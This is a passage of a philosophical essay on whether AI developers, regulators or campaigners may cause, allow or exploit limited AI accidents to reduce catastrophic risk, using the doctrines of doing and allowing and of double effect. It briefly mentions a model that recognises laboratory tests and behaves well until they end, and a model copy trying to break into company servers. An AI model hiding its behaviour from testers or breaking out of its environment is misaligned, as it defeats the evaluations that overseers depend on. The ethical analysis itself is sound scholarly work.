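A developer could adopt a rule never to accept deaths in order to lower the risk of catastrophe, even when its own calculation favours accepting them. *Clues for consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) offers some support for such a rule. It replies to Lenman that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that people can follow strategies based on those patterns even though they cannot trace all the results of a single act.

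A rule does better than case-by-case judgement when the judgement is poor enough. Suppose that of every three plans like the release, one would save 160,000 lives by lowering the risk and two would each lose 160,000 by raising it. Each plan also kills 1,000 people directly. Developers profit from releasing products, so they have a motive to find the arguments for release convincing. If they approve 90% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones, then for every three plans they save 143,100 lives in expectation and lose 257,600. A rule against all such plans would save 114,500 lives by comparison. If developers still approved 90% of the good plans, they would do better than the rule only by approving fewer than about 44% of the bad ones.

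This result assumes that bad plans outnumber good ones. If the two were equally common, the same biased developers would do slightly better than the rule. A consequentialist therefore needs some reason to think that plans of this kind usually fail.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has claimed that following common-sense principles such as "ends don't justify the means" often has unexpectedly good results, and that breaking them often has unexpectedly bad ones. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* quotes the claim and asks why a pattern found in everyday life should hold over the very long term. That objection is good when the stakes are 10²³ future lives, but weaker in the running case, where the main question is how companies and governments will behave over the next few years, and there is plenty of experience of people who were sure that a harmful act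 would turn out for the best.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could cause too many disasters even if they were all unselfish and unbiased. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members can each take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step and acts if the estimate is positive. Because any member can take the step alone, the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome.

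In one of their examples, the step is harmful and has a true value of −1. The estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 1. One developer acting alone has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the step is beneficial. For N developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84ᴺ

This comes to about 50% for four developers and 82% for ten. Bostrom and colleagues call the problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It applies to the release if several companies have similar systems and each is considering whether a limited disaster would do some good.

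The example assumes that the errors are independent. AI companies read much of the same research and hire many of the same people, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. This lowers the chance that at least one goes ahead wrongly, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence that they are right.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers could share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to existing laws. If they cannot communicate, each should require more than a barely positive estimate before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad steps are equally common, each of two developers should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. So a developer who puts the chance of a harmful response at 9%, just below the break-even point, should hold back if others could make the same choice.

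The curse also works in reverse. If any one of several engineers can prevent a disaster, the one who thinks least of its benefits will decide, and will tend to prevent even disasters that would have done good. This seems to give an engineer reason to hesitate before stopping an accident. But deferring to existing laws and customs, one of the suggested remedies, would normally mean preventing it. Preventing a useful accident is also easier to correct than allowing a harmful one, because deaths are permanent and campaigners can still use a later accident or near miss.

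A different objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their view. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. But Ellsberg published information, so an employee who leaked evidence that an AI system was dangerous would follow his example much more closely than one who let the system kill people.

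### Secrecy and lost credibility

A developer that allowed the disaster would have little credibility if it campaigned for a ban afterwards. Sterri and Skjelbred's own proposal to exploit unrest over automation faces a similar problem, and they discuss avoiding it by having one group speed up automation while another organises the backlash. They leave open whether the groups could coordinate without the public finding out, and discovery would defeat the purpose.

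The release would need a similar division of labour, and even a small chance of exposure would matter. If exposure reduced the chance of a helpful response from 20% to 10% in the worked example, a 1% chance of exposure would add 8,000 expected deaths, eight times the direct harm, and a 50% chance would add 400,000. Exposure would be quite likely, because investigators would search the company's records after 1,000 deaths. Even the Hugging Face break-in led US states to ask for documents to be kept.

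Secrecy also makes bad judgement harder to correct. A developer with a secret plan cannot ask outsiders to check its estimate of d or let other companies vote on the plan. If it published the plan and its reasons for expecting a later catastrophe, that might alarm governments enough to make the deaths unnecessary.

Campaigners who openly prepare to exploit accidents do not have this problem if they also support efforts to prevent them. But Cappelen and colleagues accept that their proposal to put more resources into exploiting accidents might make accidents more likely. If campaigners take those resources from prevention, the public may later ask what they did to stop the accident.

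### When a harmless test would do instead

Mogensen notes that under the maximality rule, an option that is permissible when there are only two choices can become impermissible when there is a third. This matters for the release because the developer could run a laboratory test instead. Suppose the test would lead to the same helpful and harmful responses as the disaster, with the same probabilities. The test would be better than the release by 1,000 lives whatever the chance of an arms race, because the uncertain effects would be the same. The developer could know this without knowing whether d was positive.

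If the test had only half the effect of the disaster, the uncertainty would not cancel out. On the 5% to 15% range, the release might lead to up to 401,000 more deaths than the test, or up to 399,000 fewer. A test is clearly better only if it has nearly the same effects as the disaster.

Tests can teach almost as much as a disaster when the question is about the AI system itself. If engineers want to know whether a safety method is holding back dangerous behaviour, they can train a copy of the model without it, keep the copy isolated, and compare it with the original. If only the copy tries to break into the company's servers, they have good evidence that the method works and that the model would be dangerous without it. They can also repeat the comparison, changing one thing at a time. A disaster happens once and usually has several causes, so it may teach them less.

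A laboratory test is a poorer substitute if the model can recognise the test and behave well until it is over. It may also miss failures that arise only when millions of people use a system or when many systems interact. A small, closely monitored release could reveal some of these failures before they killed anyone. Tests can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so any expected deaths from a test have to count against it.

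On the political route, a test can give governments the same facts as a disaster without the same shock. If officials would act on good evidence, the release would add little. It could still influence people who would ignore the test and respond only to deaths, but their response is especially hard to predict.

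## Causing a disaster, allowing it, and making use of it

Even if the developer in the running case could show that releasing its system would lower the probability of catastrophe, it would still have to justify killing 1,000 people to achieve this. The expected-value formula gives those deaths the same weight as 1,000 deaths that the developer merely failed to prevent, but most people see a moral difference. According to the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A benefit large enough to justify letting someone die might therefore be too small to justify killing someone.

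### Where the line falls

Fiona Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* begins with two cases. In the first, a mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die. It seems permissible for her to drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it down the hill, where it will crush Charlie. Pushing it seems wrong, although in both cases one man would die and two would live.

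Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person affects the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove an obstacle that would have stopped it, which Foot called *enabling*.

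Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, distinguished harmful action from harmful inaction by a person's most direct contribution to the harm. The worker who drives past Charlie is doing something, but her most direct contribution to his death is not freeing him. When she pushes the boulder, her most direct contribution is the push.

Foot and Quinn both thought that people's rights against interference are stronger than their rights to be helped. But actively removing a safeguard counts as allowing harm on Foot's account, as most philosophers read it, and as doing harm on Quinn's. The disagreement matters for regulators who loosen safety rules.

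### Whether the difference has any moral weight

Rachels argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. In his best-known example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. If Jones behaves as badly as Smith, then killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and most killings must seem worse for some other reason, such as the killer's motives.

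Quinn replied that two acts can be equally bad even if one is normally harder to justify. Police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter someone's home without permission, yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Smith and Jones both act without any justification, so comparing them is little help in judging the release, where the question is how much good would justify the deaths.

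The philosopher Shelly Kagan also rejected Rachels's inference. Moral factors need not simply add up, so a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large difference in another. But Kagan, like Rachels, criticizes the doctrine. He argues that nobody has found a definition of doing harm that both sorts cases correctly and picks out something that matters.

A person can merely allow harm even if the victim would have been better off had that person never existed. Kagan imagines a king's younger son who squanders his inheritance and starves when his elder brother, the new king, refuses him food. The king merely lets his brother starve, although without him the younger brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. Defining doing harm as leaving someone worse off than if one had never existed would therefore wrongly imply that the king does harm to his brother.

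McMahan raises a more basic doubt in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*. When someone must either kill one person to save two or let the two die, McMahan finds it hard to believe that how that person acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole extra life lost by letting the two die.

Woollard (2013) gives the most developed answer in *If This Is My Body*. A car belongs to its owner only if her wishes about it count for more than other people's. If anyone could take it whenever they had a better use for it, it would be common property. Woollard argues that the same is true of a person's body. Her view supports a constraint against doing harm, so others may not damage a person's body just because that would do more good. It also supports a permission to allow harm, so people do not have to put their bodies and belongings at the service of everyone who needs help.

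Neither protection is absolute, since Woollard accepts that others may sometimes override a person's authority over what belongs to her. But a net benefit alone does not justify doing so. This gives a clear objection to the release, which would treat 1,000 people's bodies as a resource for reducing risk. A consequentialist can reply that nobody's body belongs to them in Woollard's sense, though few people would easily accept that.

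Woollard's argument gives much less support to someone who allows a disaster. The permission to allow harm exists so that people don't have to give up what is theirs. In the Crucial Scenario of Cappelen and his co-authors, an engineer could save a small city by leaving a safety technology switched on. Leaving it on would take nothing of her own from her, so it is hard to see how the permission would cover switching it off.

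### Whether leveraging means allowing accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred object to accident leveraging because they think the strategy cannot start without making serious harm more likely. They add that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne never argue that this is permissible. Terrorists use harm to create the fear they need, and Sterri and Skjelbred think their own plan to exploit automation is further from this because firms may normally replace workers with machines if they give due notice, and because automation promises to benefit almost everyone in the long run, including many of those it first harms.

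The claim that leveraging needs more accidents is too strong. The chance of getting a ban through an accident is the chance of an accident multiplied by the chance that it leads to a ban. If these are 20% and 10%, the chance of a ban is 2%. Well-prepared campaigners might raise the second figure to 30%, which would triple the chance of a ban to 6% without any more accidents. Making accidents more likely would have the same effect only if their chance rose to 60%. Cappelen and colleagues define leveraging as work on the chance that an accident leads to a ban. The comparison with terrorism fits only people who try to make accidents more likely.

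In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they support causing or allowing accidents. They use "allowing" in their strict sense, which applies especially when others ordinarily expect the agent to help and the agent knows the accident was preventable.

This definition makes "allowing" partly a moral term, because it depends on what others may expect of the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against building morality into the distinction in this way. If "allowing" already implies that someone failed to give expected help, we have to settle what people may expect of safety researchers before we can decide whether they allowed an accident. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues suggest that moral judgement also influences whether people ordinarily describe an act as doing or allowing. Critics and supporters of leveraging may therefore choose the word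 that suits a verdict they have already reached.

The reply also has to fit with Cappelen and colleagues' earlier remark that supporters of leveraging "may have reason" to prefer liability to licensing, because liability prevents fewer accidents. A regulator who acted on this reason would clearly meet the first condition in their definition of allowing, since protecting the public is his job. It is less clear that he would meet the second, because he knows that licensing would prevent some accidents but may never know that it would have prevented a particular one.

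A fire inspector faces the same uncertainty. Suppose he is responsible for 1,000 buildings, and inspections would cut each building's yearly chance of a fatal fire from 2% to 1%. If he stops inspecting, he should expect about 20 fatal fires a year instead of 10. He could not identify any one fire that an inspection would have stopped, but it would be absurd to conclude that he allowed none of them. If this general knowledge is enough for the inspector to count as allowing fires, it is enough for the regulator to count as allowing accidents, and the regulator therefore falls within the definition. At least in his case, leveraging does give a reason to allow accidents.

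Cappelen and his co-authors could answer that they were addressing campaigners, whom nobody expects to prevent AI accidents. But the campaigners would be asking a regulator to act for a reason he should not act on. A better answer is that "may have reason" leaves room for stronger reasons on the other side, though they would then be conceding that leveraging accidents is some reason to allow them. Dropping the remark would be simpler, because campaigners can make better use of accidents under either regime.

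Allowing accidents is not always wrong. Officials who set a speed limit know that a lower one would save lives, and most people accept their decision because faster travel is useful. A regulator might likewise choose liability because it brings useful products to people sooner. He would still be allowing the extra accidents, but he could defend the policy to those at risk by pointing to what they gain. A regulator who chose liability because he wanted the accidents could not defend it this way, and his intention raises a separate objection.

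### Releasing a system and withholding a fix

A developer that releases a system despite foreseeing deaths does harm on both Foot's account and Quinn's, because it starts the sequence that kills people. This is true even if the deaths are only probable. Someone who poisons a victim's meals kills him if he dies from the poison, even if it had a 20% chance of failing.

Companies often say that if they held back, a rival would release something just as dangerous. A rival's plans can change how many deaths a developer should expect its release to add, but they do not turn killing into letting die. In a similar case described by Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done exactly the same. Franz is still just as much a killer, and Howard-Snyder says his wrongdoing is no less either.

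It is less clear who does the harm when a criminal misuses the system. Quinn suggested that the doctrine might not apply to harm that is remote from what a person does and more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) answer with the case of an arms trader. A dictatorship wants to buy weapons to murder civilians, and will buy them from a competitor if the trader refuses. It seems he should still refuse, which is hard to explain if only the dictatorship would be doing harm. The example is persuasive because the trader knows what this buyer will do. A developer that serves millions of people, and expects a few of them to be criminals, can more plausibly say that the criminals do the harm. Woollard has argued that how the doctrine applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that society has yet to establish.

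Suppose instead that the developer discovers a fatal fault after release, prepares a fix and then withholds it. The developer's duty to issue the fix is stronger because it released the faulty system, even though withholding a fix is an inaction and so looks like allowing harm.

Jason Hanna's work on a poisoner helps to show how strong the duty to stop a harm one has set in motion is. A woman puts poison in a teapot in the morning, and one person will drink from it in the afternoon. If she changes her mind, it seems that she must warn him even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. Ordinarily, someone who could save either one stranger or five should save the five. But even if five people were about to drink the tea, she may not drive over an unconscious person blocking the only road to them. Her duty to stop the harm therefore seems stronger than a duty to rescue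 strangers but weaker than the duty not to kill.

On this view, the developer should send out the fix even if its engineers could save somewhat more people by working on something else. If it could not have known about the fault when it released the system, it would deserve less blame for the release, but it would still have to repair its own product. A company that found the same fault in a rival's product would be a bystander with no such prior responsibility, but it would still have a strong reason to pass on a fix it could easily provide.

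### Removing a safeguard

Foot's and Quinn's accounts both have trouble with people who remove protection. McMahan imagines someone jumping from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has placed below. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, he kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he seems only to let the jumper die, even though he removes the same protection.

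McMahan concludes that removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either still needs their effort or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm. His conditions also cover people who act as a team or on one another's behalf, so a second firefighter who moved the net could also count as allowing harm.

Woollard thinks ownership matters more. If Bob's car is parked where it would stop a boulder from hitting Victor, and Bob drives it away to get to hospital, he merely refuses to let Victor use his car, but if the car belongs to Victor, Bob does harm to Victor by driving it away. Other philosophers put removing barriers in a third category. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people must give up more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

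On McMahan's view, whether a regulator who removes a protection does harm or allows it depends on whether the protection needs continued effort from the government. Suppose the law requires AI companies to monitor their systems, and the companies comply only because government inspectors keep checking. A regulator who withdraws the inspectors allows whatever harm follows. If the monitors would keep running without any help from the government, and he orders companies to switch them off, he does harm.

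Woollard's view may be less favourable to the regulator. Bob owns his car, but the regulator only administers the safety rules for the public, who pay for them and rely on them, so removing them is more like driving away Victor's car. One important difference is that a government has legitimate authority to change its rules, while Bob has no authority over Victor's car. But the government's authority exists to serve the people the rules protect, so it is a poor excuse for exposing them to accidents in the hope of alarming everyone else.

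The regulator's role matters even if he only allows the harm. He has accepted a duty to deal with weaknesses in the safety rules, and the public takes fewer precautions because it trusts him to do so. A passer-by who notices such a weakness might reasonably leave it to someone else.

### Choosing other work and campaigning afterwards

A researcher who studies protein folding instead of AI safety may make an AI accident slightly more likely. But she allows the accident only in the loose sense that everyone does, because nobody was relying on her to prevent it and she does not know that she could.

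In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels maintains that letting distant people die of hunger is just as bad as killing them. If he is right, she cannot excuse her choice by saying that she only allows harm. But neither can anyone who spends money on trivial things instead of famine relief, so his view would condemn much more than accident leveraging.

Her duties change if she takes a job watching for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The on-call staff had a duty to respond that other researchers did not have, because their colleagues were relying on them. She may resign from such a job to campaign for a ban, but she should first make sure somebody else is watching. If she ignores an alert because an accident would help the campaign, she allows the accident in the sense that Cappelen and his co-authors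 describe.

An advocate who begins work after an accident neither causes nor allows it, since nobody can prevent what has already happened. Making use of a disaster is easiest to defend in this case. It is harder to defend if the advocate had earlier helped weaken the safeguards, because campaigning afterward does not remove responsibility for having done so.

### The paralysis argument

These classifications would be useless if people did harm whenever their acts had bad effects, however remote. The engineers who saved the city in the Crucial Scenario would then have killed everyone, because the city's destruction would have led to a ban in time to prevent those deaths.

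MacAskill and Mogensen show that this way of counting could apply even to everyday acts. Driving to the supermarket, like helping the old lady in Greaves's example, can change which children other people conceive. Over the generations, the people who exist because of that drive will cause some fatal road accidents and prevent others. A consequentialist can treat these unforeseeable deaths and rescues as cancelling out, but someone who thinks that doing harm is especially hard to justify can't do this so easily, because saving one person does not normally make up for killing another.

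MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the problem with a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and whoever rolls them receives a dollar. On standard non-consequentialist views, rolling is wrong. But everyday acts are very similar gambles, so these views seem to imply that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen call this the *paralysis argument*. They regard its conclusion as absurd and offer this as a reason to doubt the standard views.

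James Lenman replies that effects nobody could foresee do not count morally. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that "foreseeable" is hard to define. If it means "above a certain probability", a person could ignore a risk of killing a million people whenever the same risk of killing one person would be small enough to ignore. They prefer to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. That would end the paralysis, but it would require far more of people than most opponents of consequentialism think morality does.

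Woollard, in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, suggests a less drastic solution. People have limited minds and cannot take every harmful consequence into account. They have to respond to harms that have some feature making them easy to notice. A version of this idea would distinguish the release from a drive to the supermarket. The developer's managers have an estimate of 1,000 deaths and know that their own product would cause them, whereas the driver has no idea who might die in a century, or how.

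The release could also start an arms race that ended in catastrophe. The managers could foresee that risk well enough to take it seriously, but the catastrophe would depend on later decisions by governments and rival companies, so it is much less clear that the developer would be killing the victims. The engineers who saved the city are easier still to defend. Even if they had read *AI Survival Stories*, they would know only that saving the city might make a ban less likely, while the people there would certainly die without their help.

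## Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Releasing the system would do harm whether the developer's managers want to sell a useful product, study the failures or frighten governments. Many people would still judge these plans differently, because the deaths play a different role in each. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, harm people intend, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than equal harm they merely foresee as a side effect.

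The usual illustration compares two wartime pilots. A terror bomber attacks a city to kill civilians and so frighten the enemy government into surrendering. A tactical bomber attacks a military base, foreseeing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Most people think that only the tactical bomber may go ahead, even if the two kill equal numbers and do equal good. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) explains that this difference matters to common-sense morality because modern wars almost always kill innocent civilians, so anyone who saw no difference between the pilots would seem to have to oppose all war or condone terrorism.

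The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who held that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. In 1949 Joseph Mangan gave four conditions for performing an act that has both a good effect and a bad one:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
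3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to permit the bad effect.

Catholic writers traditionally treat the ban on intending an innocent person's death as absolute. On that version, no reduction in the probability of catastrophe could justify killing people to frighten governments. Secular versions usually require only a stronger justification for intended harm than for harm that is a side effect.

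The fact that a harm is a side effect does not excuse it by itself. A doctor who gave a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones could not defend it by saying that she intended only to relieve the pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that plausible versions of the doctrine require people to minimise the harm they foresee and look for less harmful alternatives.

### What each route needs from the victims

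On the political route, the alarm usually comes from the suffering itself. People see the dead and injured, fear they could be next, and demand that governments act. Staff who want the release for this reason are relying on the deaths, much as the terror bomber does.

The learning route is different because engineers need information about how the system failed. Suppose an AI system controls hospital ventilators and wrongly cuts off a patient's oxygen. Engineers can diagnose the failure equally well whether the patient dies or a nurse restores the oxygen in time, because the log records the faulty command in both cases.

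One test is therefore whether the plan would work equally well if every fatal accident the developer expects turned out to be a near miss, and everyone knew that nobody had been harmed. If it would, harm is not the plan's means. The ventilator engineers pass this test, but staff who think that only 1,000 deaths will move governments do not. They are relying on the deaths, even if they are wrong about governments, which sometimes react strongly to accidents that kill nobody.

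Under this test, harm can be a means on the learning route and need not be one on the political route. If a medical AI recommends new combinations of drugs, engineers may discover which are lethal only from the patients who die. A pharmacist who refused to supply the drugs would save the patients but leave the engineers ignorant, so the learning depends on the deaths. However, a campaigner who believes a well-publicised near miss would be enough to win a ban does not need anyone to die.

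Passing the test is not enough to justify the release, because the doctrine also requires minimising harm, which rules out killing people for information that a safe test could provide.

The developer's case is therefore strongest when no test could have revealed the fault. If the developer also monitored the system and was ready to shut it down at the first sign of trouble, any remaining deaths might be an unavoidable side effect, but the developer would still have to show that the benefit was large enough to justify them.

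### A regulator who hopes for an accident

Vredenburgh applies the doctrine to government. She begins by questioning whether careful reflection would lead politicians to ban dangerous AI. The obvious basis for a ban is the *precautionary principle*, which is roughly that people should not choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. But the result depends on whether they apply it to each decision separately or to many together. Suppose each of 100 new AI systems adds a 0.1% chance of extinction. A regulator who considers them one at a time may find every risk too small to trigger the principle, although the combined risk is about 9.5%.

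The principle does not determine which way to apply it. Vredenburgh expects politicians to take a short-term view of AI because they have done so with climate change. That seems to leave only the strategy of deploying AI and hoping for accidents.

Her regulator follows this strategy when he reads the safety rules loosely in the hope that an accident will build support for a ban. Since he intends the harm to benefit other people, he seems to use the victims as a *mere means*. The phrase comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people must never treat a person only as a tool. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but not as a mere means, because the driver freely agreed to the journey. The people who die in the regulator's accident did not agree to be used in this way.

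Whether the regulator causes the harm or only allows it makes little difference. McMahan describes a passer-by who could save an injured man with first aid, at a one-in-10,000 risk of catching a fatal disease. She is willing to take that risk until she notices his organ donor's card, and then she lets him die so that two of her friends can have his organs. McMahan thinks the passer-by could permissibly have refused to help because of the risk to herself, but that letting the man die for his organs is especially objectionable. An engineer who leaves a safety technology switched off in the hope of a ban is open to the same objection, and has less excuse, because switching it on would put her in no danger.

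A regulator who left the rules equally weak to promote economic growth would not be using the victims, if the doctrine of double effect is correct. But he would have no reason to aim for an accident of a useful size. He might relax the rules both for office software that never causes a dramatic accident and for a biological design tool whose first serious accident is a pandemic. A regulator who wanted an accident could relax the rules for the office software and keep those for the design tool strict. This is why Vredenburgh thinks that decision-makers who respect the objection to using people would leave humanity's survival largely to luck.

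Relying on luck is a real difficulty for anyone whose only plan is to wait for an accident, but it is also a difficulty for a regulator who wants one. He could only guess how many people the accident would kill and how the public would react. Between hoping for accidents and ignoring them, a conscientious regulator can enforce the rules strictly while drafting a ban that legislators could pass soon after an accident that happened anyway. This would give him some influence over the response without exposing anyone to extra danger.

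### Profiting from people's involvement

Applying the doctrine requires knowing what someone intends, and Jonathan Bennett argued that this is harder than it looks. The terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war ends. If they had secretly survived in deep shelters, the enemy would still have surrendered. The bomber could therefore say he intended them to appear dead and merely foresaw that they would die.

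Few people would accept this excuse. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's story of explorers trapped in a flooding cave behind a man stuck in its mouth. They have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. His death seems too close to what they intend for them to call it a side effect, but it is hard to say how close is too close. Philosophers call this the *closeness problem*. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys several versions of it and concludes that the strongest remains unsolved.

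The staff who count on public alarm could use Bennett's excuse and say they need only the belief that 1,000 users have died, which a perfect hoax could also produce. The near-miss test makes this excuse harder to use, because in that test everyone knows that nobody died, so the plan would fail. The staff could still insist that they intend only the belief, but they are not planning a hoax, so they are relying on real deaths to produce it.

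Quinn tried to avoid the problem with a version of the doctrine that doesn't depend on whether the agent strictly intends the harm. It applies to what he called *direct agency*, in which someone deliberately involves people in something in order to profit from their involvement, and they are harmed as a result. Quinn thought that direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful *indirect* agency, in which the victims' involvement is no part of the plan. The terror bomber intends the explosions to hit the civilians, so his agency is direct even if he would be pleased to learn that they had survived. According to Quinn, the bomber treats his victims as if they were available for his purposes.

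The political route clearly falls under Quinn's version, since the victims' involvement in the accident is what alarms everyone else. Part of the learning route does too, though less obviously. A developer that releases a system to see how it fails with real users deliberately involves those users and benefits from their involvement. If the failures kill some of them, the developer's agency is direct in Quinn's sense, even though a near miss would have taught it just as much. People who never used the system but die when it disables a power grid are not involved in the same way, unless the developer also wanted to study the system's effects on them.

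Quinn's version may cover too much. McMahan imagines someone who asks a wealthy uncle to run out into the rain and close the car windows. Lightning has a one-in-a-million chance of striking the uncle, and it does. The request involved him in a plan and led to his death, but it was not wrong. Quinn could reply that his doctrine applies only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended, and asking for help violates no right.

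McMahan then changes the case so that the nephew sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will kill him and he will inherit the fortune. The request and the risk are the same, so it still violates no right on Quinn's account, yet it now seems seriously wrong. McMahan therefore revises the doctrine to count against plans that involve people when the intended effect on them is bad in itself, or when the agent believes that effect is enough to cause significant harm or a high probability of it. He treats exposure to risk as bad in itself, so the greedy nephew's plan is objectionable because he intends to expose his uncle to the lightning, while the nephew in the earlier case only wants the windows closed.

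Vredenburgh's regulators differ in much the same way. The one who wants an accident resembles the greedy nephew, because he exposes each member of the public to a small risk and hopes that someone will die as a result. The one who wants economic growth is more like the nephew who wants the windows closed. But his decision needs far more justification, because a small risk to each member of a large public will almost certainly cause some deaths, whereas an uncle who faces a one-in-a-million risk is almost sure to survive.

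The number of users also creates a problem for McMahan's version. If 10 million people use the developer's system and 1,000 die, each user faces a risk of one in 10,000. With a billion users, the risk falls to one in a million, the same as the uncle's, but 1,000 people still die. A developer that wanted only information could then say that it never intended anything likely to harm any particular user. It would be strange if a company could escape the objection by gaining more users, so a good version of the doctrine must consider what the company expects to happen to its users as a group.

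Fischer and colleagues raise another problem for Quinn, which matters here because nobody can choose exactly which accident will happen. They describe a terror bomber who aims at a school, misses and hits a hospital. The deaths there frighten the enemy just as she wanted, but she never planned to involve the patients. Under Quinn's wording, this seems to be indirect agency. Similarly, a regulator might hope for a deadly accident with self-driving cars and get his ban because of one at a chemical plant instead. It would be hard to believe he had wronged the victims any less because he had expected different ones.

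### Whether intention settles what is permissible

All these versions assume that an agent's intentions can make an act wrong. McMahan (2009) notes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that moral philosophers generally agreed with this until about forty years before he wrote. Judith Jarvis Thomson was among those who later rejected it. If a pilot asks whether he may bomb a factory, it seems odd to tell him to consider his motives rather than the factory, the civilians who live near it and the likely effect on the war.

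In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon argues that the doctrine is wrong and offers an explanation of why it seems right. People use moral principles both to decide what to do and to assess how someone else decided. An intention may show that a person reasoned badly without making the act itself impermissible. In his exchange with Dancy, Scanlon says the disputed killings are wrong because the expected benefit does not justify an exception to the rule against killing. On this view, terror bombing is wrong because frightening the enemy is not the sort of benefit that can justify killing civilians. Scanlon leaves open whether intentions affect permissibility in other cases.

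On this view, Vredenburgh's first regulator could permissibly adopt the weak rules if economic growth really justified them, even if he secretly hoped for an accident, though he would deserve criticism for his reasons. But growth would justify only a certain amount of risk, and he could not weaken the rules further just to make a useful accident more likely. He would have no more freedom to weaken them than the regulator who cared only about growth, so most of Vredenburgh's dilemma would remain.

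Critics such as Thomson and Rachels object that the doctrine makes the permissibility of an act depend on the character of the person who performs it. FitzPatrick (2003) defends the doctrine in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*. He thinks this objection rests on a misunderstanding, which he tries to correct by distinguishing types from particular instances. One way to develop the idea is to ask whether a type of plan is acceptable, such as killing users to frighten governments, rather than what one manager privately feels. A company's board could then judge a proposal from its written reasons without knowing anyone's private motives.

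Intentions also affect what people do next, even if they do not determine what is permissible. A developer that wants information has good reason to stop the system after the first death, because it already has the log. A developer that wants public alarm has a reason to let the system keep running, and may prefer not to install a monitor, warn users or help investigators find an easy repair. Outsiders who knew only that both companies planned to release the same product would not see this difference.

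Intentions can be difficult to identify fairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people are more likely to call an effect intentional if they disapprove of it. Opponents of the release may therefore describe the deaths as intended because they already think the release is wrong. The near-miss test helps a little, because the staff have to say what they expect to achieve if nobody dies, and opponents and supporters can both check that answer against the plan.

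### Releasing a system because accidents would be instructive

Real motives are often mixed. Suppose the developer mainly wants to sell a useful product but considers 1,000 deaths reason enough not to release it. Its managers then realise that any accident would teach their engineers how to prevent even more deaths later. They release the product partly for this reason, though they would be glad if no accident happened.

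Frances Kamm's work suggests that people who accept limited AI accidents to lower the risk of catastrophe might not intend those accidents. She distinguishes acting *in order to* produce an effect from acting *because* it will occur, and calls her principle the doctrine of triple effect. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) describes her example of a host who wants to throw a party for fun but would not do so if left to clean up alone. The host expects the guests to feel indebted and help. Kamm thinks the host throws the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

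Kamm uses the distinction to answer a case that Thomson raised against the doctrine of double effect. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where one person is sitting. The side track loops back towards the five, so they will survive only if the trolley hits the one person and stops. Thomson thought the bystander may still divert it. Kamm replies that the bystander diverts the trolley because it will hit the one person, but not in order to hit him.

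This limits what the near-miss test can show. The host would cancel the party if the guests would not feel indebted, yet on Kamm's view the host does not intend their indebtedness. So the fact that a plan would fail without some harm does not conclusively prove that anyone intends the harm, though a plan that would work equally well without the harm still passes the test.

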